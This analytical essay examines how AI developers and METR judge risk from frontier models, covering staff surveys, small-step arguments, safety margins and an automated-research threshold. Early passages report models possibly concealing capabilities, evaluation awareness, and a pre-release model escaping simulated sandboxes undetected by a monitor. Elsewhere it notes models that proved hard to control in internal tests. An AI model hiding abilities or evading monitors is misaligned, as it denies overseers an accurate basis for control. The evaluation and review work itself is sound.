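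The objection is serious, but the tests still have some value because a model has to be quite good at concealment before it can consistently conceal that skill. If the ability grows gradually, developers may catch clumsy early attempts, as in the reply to Bostrom. The argument fails if the ability arrives suddenly between one model and the next. Anthropic lists this possibility among its report's limitations. It also lists the possibilities that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes and that evaluation awareness is more common. Partly because of such uncertainty, it rated the overall risk "low", although its individual claims supported a rating of "very low".

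The claim is harder to make about newer models. AISI told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. These results come from a weak sandbox and don't refute the July claim about Mythos 5, but a developer could not simply apply that claim to Mythos 5.2.

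In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of Anthropic's argument. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had indeed been low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

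METR's agreement gives Anthropic less support than it may seem to. Anthropic had offered several kinds of evidence, but METR's confidence rested mostly on what the model could not do, and that evidence weakens as models become more capable. The same methods might have produced much the same report even if the next model had been dangerous.

METR based its review on the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

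## The judgement of the people building the system

When tests can no longer establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, a developer can still ask the people who work with it. Staff watch the model attempt long, messy tasks that tests don't include, and they know where it gets stuck. In February 2026, Anthropic relied heavily on staff opinions to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". This was Anthropic's threshold for automated research at the time. It has since replaced that threshold with measures of cost and of the pace of progress.

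The company had a set of research tasks for ruling this ability out. Opus 4.6 exceeded the limits on most of them:

| Task | Limit | Best result of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code for AI chips | 100 times | 427 times |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Helping a weaker model with a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests | 66% |

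Anthropic concluded that these tasks were no longer useful for ruling anything out and stopped using them. It based its decision mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. It also argued that measuring a model's effect on real research might eventually be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks.

### The Opus 4.6 survey

The survey asked 16 members of the technical staff whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, meaning that it could take over the researcher's job. They were to assume that the model would have better tools and better scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and lets it act).

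Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users. This time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles. It explained that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model can't have an informed opinion of it.

Eleven of the 16 answered that a replacement was unlikely within three months. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Some of these five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in its February risk report: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold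 as defined."

The written comments were more mixed. Staff complained that Opus 4.6 lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. But several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job. With some help, it had occasionally done a week of an entry-level researcher's work in less than a day.

Anthropic acknowledged the doubt, calling its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also wrote a separate report on the risk of sabotage, which its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. It therefore did not rely on the 16 opinions alone, but it did use them to justify its official finding that the model was below the threshold.

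### METR's review

METR obtained the survey questions in March 2026 and published its findings in May. The most damaging criticism in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is that the lowest probability an employee could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45 per cent had to tick the same box as someone who put it at one in a million.

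The answers are compatible with a wide range of probabilities. If "unlikely" means anything from 0 to 50 per cent, "likely" means 50 to 100, and "already possible" means 100, the average probability among the 16 could have been anywhere from 22 to 66 per cent before Anthropic contacted anyone. Even if all 16 had ended up choosing "unlikely", the average could still have been almost 50 per cent. Anthropic wanted to show that the risk was very low, and no set of answers to this question could have shown that.

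METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged staff towards a reassuring answer. The title included "ASL 4", the name for the stricter level of safeguards that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the introduction said that staff's answers would be a main input to that decision. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees who did expect to see them had to contradict the form.

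The follow-up conversations raised another problem. Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk, so any corrections could only lower the count of people who saw that risk. Suppose that 30 employees out of 100 believe a model has crossed a threshold, and that one person in ten ticks the wrong box. The first count will be 34 in favour: 27 who mean it and 7 who don't. If the company re-interviews only those 34, it will correct the 7 and finish with 27, because it will miss the 3 believers who ticked "unlikely" by mistake. This error is small, and METR called the issue minor. The error could be larger if people soften their views when a colleague asks them to explain an alarming answer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

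One of the five never withdrew the original answer. According to Anthropic, this person "was clearly answering something different", and the company counted the missing reply as a no. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant fault. It would have been accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one did not answer the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

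The survey was also too narrow for the conclusion Anthropic drew from it. The company argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any important field, but an engineer who trains language models has no special insight into whether a model could run a chemistry project. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for the other fields. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

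METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own test results and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a scientific field. The lack of such reports is quite strong evidence. A company might hide a break-in, but a customer who had replaced a research team with the model would probably tell people, or a competitor would notice. METR thought the survey gave little reason to believe the risk was very low, and said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had had only the evidence in the original report.

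### How well insiders judge

METR had a particular reason to distrust people's opinions about how AI affects their own work. In 2025 it ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. It asked for predictions beforehand, asked the programmers afterwards how much the tools had helped, and measured how long the work took.

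| | Time taken with AI, compared with working without it |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
| Programmers' prediction | 24% less |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the programmers typically believed they had done it in 80 with AI, when they had needed 119. Months of first-hand experience had hardly changed their minds. The 95 per cent interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent, but even a 2 per cent slowdown is far from the 20 per cent saving they believed in.

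The trial does not show that AI slows programmers down today. METR's *February 2026 progress report* found that programmers from the first trial now appeared to work about 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent faster, though neither result excluded a small slowdown. METR thought that the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment missed the tasks where it helped most. The tools had changed since the first trial, but that trial still shows that people who used AI every day misjudged whether it sped them up or slowed them down.

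This result gives Anthropic's survey some support, because if people who work with AI tend to overrate it, their doubt that it can replace a colleague means more. But a programmer who overestimates the time a tool saves may still underestimate how much of the job a model could do alone, because few people try to hand over the whole job. Staff may also never have seen the model at its best. Opus 4.6 reached its 427-fold speed-up only with experimental scaffolding, and its best result with the standard scaffolding was 190-fold. METR was especially doubtful that staff could judge the upper limit of a model they had not used for long.

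Experts have also underestimated AI progress. In the winter of 2024–25, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with excellent forecasting records. Most expected that an AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. When the institute checked with the test's makers, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

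This mistake affected their estimate of the danger. The typical expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached that level on the test. By their own reasoning, the experts should have raised their estimate fivefold within a few months. They were biologists, mostly without inside knowledge of AI companies, and people who train models might have predicted the date of the result better. The laboratory trial with novices also later showed that a model with a high virology score helps beginners much less than one might expect. But a company that asks biologists whether its model is dangerous is relying on people who may have an outdated idea of what models can do.

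Staff may even mislead a reader with a correct answer, if the reader needs the answer to a different question. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees voted with emoji. In October 2026 they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

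Both figures could be right. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

If 55 per cent of the work becomes 12 times faster (s = 0.55, k = 12), the project as a whole moves only about twice as fast. The other 45 per cent might include waiting for a training run or deciding what to try next. An employee who spends the day on the accelerated part will still feel 12 times faster. Brinsa reports that one researcher used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tries far more ideas. Many of those extra experiments may be worth little, and they all compete for the same chips.

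The spread of estimates in the Opus 4.6 survey is another reason to be careful with such numbers. Anthropic reported that the 16 employees estimated their own productivity gains at 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100. Some of that spread must come from differences in their jobs, but the rest probably arises because there is no agreed way to estimate how long work would have taken without help.

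### Why sixteen opinions may count as two

When people make mistakes independently, the mistakes tend to cancel out, so the average of 16 guesses is much more accurate than a single guess. But colleagues use the same model with the same tools, read the same internal messages and hear the same predictions from their managers, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

Statisticians can put a number on the loss. Suppose each of n people makes an estimate whose error has variance σ², a measure of how widely errors spread, and that any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is then

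(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent people would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 16 people whose errors correlate at 0.5, m is 16 ÷ 8.5, or about 1.9. Asking more colleagues hardly helps:

| Correlation of errors | 16 people are worth | 160 people are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
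|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 160 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Nobody has measured the correlation among Anthropic's staff, and 0.5 is only an illustration. The correlation may be lower for questions about a person's own work, because a chip specialist and a data engineer see different failures. It is probably higher for questions about what a model will be able to do in three months, because nobody has experience of that and everyone has heard the same forecasts.

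METR recommended a larger sample, which helps if the correlation between employees' errors is low. If it is high, a company gains more by asking different people. Suppose it replaces 8 of the 16 employees with outsiders, whose errors correlate at 0.5 with each other but at only 0.1 with the employees' errors. The mixed group then provides as much information as 3.0 independent people, which is more than any number of employees could provide. The outsiders would need enough time with the model to form a view, and companies are often reluctant to give them that.

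Disagreement is more surprising among people who share most of their information than among strangers, so it is worth finding out what the five dissenters out of 16 have seen. Anthropic asked them but published only a general account of their replies.

A company must also decide how many dissenters are too many. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic's rule was that a majority of the staff surveyed had to think the model could not do a junior researcher's job. For Opus 4.6, it set no number in advance, though it expected a model above the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" across most areas of the company. A majority vote does not suit a claim that something is very unlikely, because if a quarter of well-informed people think a model can already do the job, the chance that they are right is not negligible.

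### Incentives and dissent

Employees also have interests that can bias their judgement in either direction. Many own shares in the company, and a finding that a model is dangerous can delay a release they have worked on for months. But they have other reasons to judge a model dangerous. Engineers like to think they have built something remarkable, some staff joined because they worry about AI, and a reputation for powerful models attracts customers.

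The people who make the final decision usually have the most at stake. NASA's engineers judged the shuttle's risk better than the managers who decided to launch Challenger. At Anthropic, the teams that test a model write a report, a separate internal team criticises it, and then the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy decide. The internal critics are a safeguard because their job is to object, but they are colleagues of the people they criticise. The survey only informed the decision.

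By late 2026 some employees were voicing their doubts outside their companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had proved hard to control in internal tests. The employees disagreed about what to do. Some expected to find a fix, some wanted training to stop, and some were debating whether to keep such models for internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

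The Axios report doesn't show what share of staff are worried. It gives no number, only the word "many", and people who talk to a journalist are unlikely to be typical, since employees who are content with their company's decisions have little reason to do so. The report is still useful evidence, because these employees were not answering a form from their employer and were describing what had happened in tests as well as giving opinions. It also makes it harder for either company to say that its staff agree that the models are not yet dangerous.

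Whether staff speak up depends partly on what they think will happen to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers rejected this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that the complaint was about the manner of communication with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals might have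 discouraged open disagreement.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has to protect secrets, and its rules apply to safety researchers too. Even so, colleagues who are unsure what the rules allow may decide to say less than they could, whatever OpenAI intended. Their silence would then be much weaker evidence that nobody has seen a problem. Suppose five employees have each seen something alarming in a model. If each has an 80 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that the company hears nothing is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If each has only a 20 per cent chance, it is 0.8⁵, or about 1 in 3. A chief executive who hears no objections would be nearly certain in the first case that nobody has seen a problem, but should be far from sure in the second.

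The Opus 4.6 survey was apparently not anonymous, since Anthropic contacted five of the respondents about their answers. There is no evidence that anyone held back, but this is a poor way to survey employees who might be nervous about giving an alarming answer, because the organisers can trace it to them and question them about it.

### How to make a survey informative

Some improvements to such surveys are easy to make. METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording and a description of how long each participant had used the model and with what access. A company could also let a third party collect the answers, so that managers never see the names, and have it question everyone who gave an alarming answer and a random selection of those who gave reassuring ones.

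Asking people what they have seen is likely to produce better answers than asking what they expect. Anthropic did some of this when it looked at how staff used Opus 4.6 and found many real research tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. A list of such failures is better evidence than a vote, because another person can check whether each task was fair and whether the model would have succeeded with better scaffolding. A company could go further by giving a model and a newly hired researcher the same assignments for a month and having someone grade the results without knowing whose they were.

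A developer can also test its employees' judgement by asking them, before each new model arrives, how likely the model is to complete particular tasks, and then checking the results. If an employee gives each of 20 tasks a 10 per cent chance, the model should complete about two of them. If it completes eight, the employee underrates new models, and the company can adjust for that next time. After a few models, the company would have a record for each employee and could measure how far their errors correlate.

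A record of past predictions is of limited use for showing that something is very unlikely. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on its probability at about 3/n. A company would therefore need about 300 independent predictions without a miss to show that events its staff call "less than 1 per cent" are that rare. Sixteen people who each made 20 predictions would supply 320, but many of their errors would be shared, so the number of independent predictions would be far smaller. A developer could learn from a well-run survey that its model probably can't yet replace a researcher, but it would need another kind of evidence to show that the chance is below 1 per cent.

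## Small steps, safety margins and trends

A developer that has run one model without disaster can argue that a slightly more capable model is almost certainly safe too. It can also plot how fast its models have been improving, extend the trend, and argue that the dangerous level of capability is still some way off. Neither argument requires a test that the new model fails, so both have become more attractive as models reach the top scores on existing tests. The arguments also depend on each other, because a small increase in capability is safe only if it stops short of the dangerous level.

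### Comparing a new model with a safe one

European regulators accept a strict version of the small-step argument. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code does not require them to bring in independent outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the earlier model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer must have no reason to expect new kinds of risk from it.

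These conditions mainly help a company that releases a smaller or lightly modified version of a model it has already assessed. A model that is clearly better than the old one, even if only slightly, does not qualify.

Companies also use a looser version of this argument. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk from its models, Anthropic extended its verdict to future models within a stated scope. METR reviewed the report and received, among other material, the internal evidence Anthropic had used to place Claude Opus 4 below its autonomy threshold. Reviewers need such evidence because a verdict on later models can be no more reliable than the verdict on the model they are compared with.

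A model that scores slightly better than a harmless one is usually harmless too, because general ability tends to improve gradually. This argument is least reliable for long tasks, where a slightly lower chance of error at each step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success.

### How small steps add up

Suppose each new model is 20 per cent more capable than the last on some scale. The thirteenth new model would be the first to exceed ten times the starting capability (1.2¹³ ≈ 10.7). A company that produces a new model every month or two would reach that level in one to two years without ever taking a large step.

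The developer usually does not know where the danger begins. Suppose it is sure only that the dangerous level lies somewhere between its present model and one ten times as capable, with every equal percentage increase equally likely to cross it. A 20 per cent step then covers

log 1.2 ÷ log 10 ≈ 7.9%

of the range, so the first step has about an 8 per cent chance of crossing into danger. If the first six steps turn out to be safe, the danger must lie in what remains of the range, and the seventh step has a 15 per cent chance of crossing. For the eleventh it is 38 per cent. A growing list of safe models would probably reassure the company's managers, as 24 successful flights reassured NASA's, while the risk of the next step was rising.

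A developer could rightly object that there may be no dangerous level in that range, and that each safe step is some evidence of this. But even if the developer starts out thinking there is an even chance of no danger in the range, the risk of the next step still rises, from 4 per cent at the start to 6.6 per cent after ten safe steps.

Noisy tests make this worse. If a test cannot distinguish models less than 10 per cent apart, a developer can find "no significant difference" ten times in a row while ability rises 2.6-fold. Medical statisticians call this problem "biocreep". If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last, the newest in a series of approved drugs can end up hardly better than a placebo.

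Developers can keep small steps from adding up to a large change by comparing every model with one fixed reference and limiting the total distance from it. Enrico Fermi's group also worked in small steps when it built the first nuclear reactor, but it kept measuring how far the whole pile was from a self-sustaining chain reaction.

### How much time a margin buys

If ability doubles every T days, then after t days it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to the remaining gap gives

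time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

A tenfold gap closes after about 3.32 doublings. If each doubling takes 105 days, the developer has about 349 days, or half that if the pace doubles.

| Gap to the threshold | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 105 days | Doubling every 52.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 213 days | 105 days | 53 days |
| 10 times | 708 days | 349 days | 174 days |
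| 100 times | 1,415 days | 698 days | 349 days |

Even a safety margin that sounds enormous gives developers little time. After the exponential growth rate doubles, a hundredfold margin lasts only as long as a tenfold margin did before.

In that time, the developer must notice that the threshold is near, decide what to do and build the safeguards. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so a margin of 174 days could run out between reports.

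The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, a tenfold gap closes in about 310 days instead of the 349 the formula gives.

Uncertainty about the current level matters more. METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the danger began at 120 hours (three working weeks) and time horizons doubled every 105 days, the central estimate would leave 349 days before that point. The low end of the interval would leave 473 days and the high end only 91, so a cautious developer would have to plan for 91.

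### Time horizons as a yardstick

METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It wrote there that the best AI agents could not yet carry out substantial projects by themselves, and that AI ability was clearly rising very fast in some sense, though it was unclear what this meant for real work.

METR estimated early on that time horizons doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks and figures in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, compared with threefold a year before 2024. A safety margin calculated from the old trend would have lasted little more than half as long as expected. The post also forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute, but a developer should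 not count on that slowdown until it happens.

Test task length may also be a poor guide to how long a job the model could do in an office, because real work has vague goals and no automatic grader. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 530 days at the 105-day pace. Naam also found that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

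This is good evidence against reading a time horizon as the length of project that a company can safely hand over to a model. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have done, an objection that Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of real requests are impossible or too vague to satisfy, no model can succeed 80 per cent of the time. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. For some dangers, such as hacking, the tidy tasks are the right test, so a developer cannot dismiss those dangers just because its model is poor at office work.

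### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI merges many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, which Ho and colleagues described, assigns each model an ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The model's expected score on the test is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores one half. A computer fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes to the known scores at once. This puts models that have taken different tests on one scale, provided enough other models have taken both, and new tests can replace old ones that have saturated.

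On such a scale, multiplying the training compute by a given factor adds a roughly fixed number of points. Steady exponential progress therefore appears as a straight line, and the time left is the gap in points divided by the points gained each year. On Anthropic's own version of the index, called AECI, the company's best models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year. A gap of 10 points would take almost nine months to close at that rate, and less than five months at 1.9 times that rate.

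Epoch AI tested whether the rate of progress had changed, using four measures that included the index and METR's time horizons. Progress had sped up on three of the four. The best fit used a separate trend line for reasoning models, which had jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate.

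Nobody knows what score on the index would be dangerous, so the index is a poor basis for a safety margin. It is much better for measuring the pace of progress, and Anthropic has defined one of its thresholds in terms of that pace.

### A threshold for faster research

In May 2026 METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February argument about automated research overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation. Under the safety policy that took effect in July, Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if three things are true:

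- The company observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year.
- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that "normal" means both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it had sustained without it. Making researchers twice as productive is not enough.

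Some signs of a speed-up were already public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* disclosed that the company's engineers had contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measured the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that each line was as valuable as before and put the figure into several standard economic models. All of them implied that AI coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's productivity. Others at METR disagreed, and even if Kwa's result was correct, it would not have met the threshold, which concerns progress rather than productivity.

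In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below the threshold. It held that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude by then wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but it thought its models had become a key reason the faster pace was continuing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) noted that Anthropic rated this risk "low" with noticeably less conviction than before.

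The private version was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

### From "may not identify" to "met"

That autumn Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which under American law requires a registration statement describing the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice in the next 15 days. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noted that the first amendment contained new text on AI safety as well as the latest accounts. Zinner compared the wording of all three versions.

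| Date (2026) | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Original filing | Anthropic "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it happens |
| 2 November | First amendment | This has already happened in the past; Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Private figures imply a factor of 1.97; a crossing by 15 July is plausible |
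| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

METR calculated the factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. "Less than 2" was correct, but METR thought "roughly 2" would have told readers more. The figure is 1.5 per cent below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. It was therefore too close to the threshold to show whether Anthropic had crossed it, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not done so by 15 July.

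Companies that sell shares list almost anything that might go wrong in their filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic's warning that it "may not identify" an acceleration is weak evidence that it will fail to. Its admission that it failed to identify one in the past is much stronger evidence, because it concerns something that happened. The admission also undermines the August argument, since a company that has missed one acceleration could have been missing another when it wrote the report.

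In the second amendment, Anthropic based its determination "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. It removed the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." It did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

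The determination came a day after the system card that placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. Both can be right, because the card covers one model and the determination covers how fast a whole series of models is improving. This is a real case of the small-step argument's weakness, which is that a company could assess every model carefully, find each one below the threshold, and still find that the series had crossed it.

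### METR's estimate of the pace

From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, and METR took no payment.

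Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks.

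The main public evidence is the AECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Measure | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

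The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. If the upper part of the distribution follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true factor exceeds 2. The choice of method adds uncertainty, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested two possible explanations. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper. For example, if scores seemed to rise by 10 points a year before and rise by 19 now, the factor is 1.9, but if the true earlier rise was 13.6 points, the factor is only 1.4. The second is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case its own scores may be the better guide.

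The cause of the current acceleration is uncertain too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI but had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Taken literally, 80 per cent of a rise from 1 to 1.9 means that AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7. That share could still meet the policy's requirement once the total reaches 2, because AI has to account for only a substantial part of the increase.

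Readers cannot check much of this, and must largely take Anthropic's and METR's word for how close Anthropic is to its own limit. METR said that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. Those forecasts may be similar to the ones behind the determination of 10 November. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as a way to keep useful details from rivals.

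### Why the evidence arrives late

In the filing, Anthropic wrote that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", meaning measures that change only after the thing they track. Researchers have to find better methods and train a model with them before anyone can score the model, so faster research shows up in the scores months after it begins.

It takes several models to tell a faster trend from one unusually good model. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend line through its earlier models, which had improved by 13.6 points a year. If that pace had doubled, models would be 5.8 points above the old line after about five months, so this score alone could fit either a lasting acceleration or a single jump. The next public model, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the old line, which seemed to fit a single jump better.

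Data on unreleased models can settle the question sooner. METR did not test these models itself, but it could see their scores and the dates when most employees gained access to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump. That argument is weaker once the internal models are included. Anthropic had published estimates of at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. METR then arrived at 1.9.

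Anthropic allows itself to act on forecasts, so it does not have to wait for benchmark results. Forecasts can give months of warning that benchmarks can't, but they are much easier to get wrong and harder for outsiders to check, because they describe a model that does not exist yet. A company could help outsiders check its forecasts by recording them with an outside group before training each model and publishing them once the model is released.

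### Cotra's reading

Four days before Anthropic announced its determination, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra also worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply the whole increase. Suppose methods used to provide a share s of the progress. To double the total, they must now arrive faster by a factor of

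(1 + s) ÷ s

which is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if it is two thirds. Cotra allowed for 2 to 3.

Research takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so making discoveries 2 to 3 times faster with the same computing power requires the equivalent of 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster discovery also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to maintain the pace. Cotra's rough final estimate was a tenfold increase in labour, as if each researcher had ten days for every day in the outside world. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

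According to Cotra, if acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up the research that produces still better ones, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz finds it alarming that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. However, METR also found that AI systems had yet to carry out major, high-impact training tasks independently. Cotra's point about easy ideas running out also counts against compounding, because part of each gain only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

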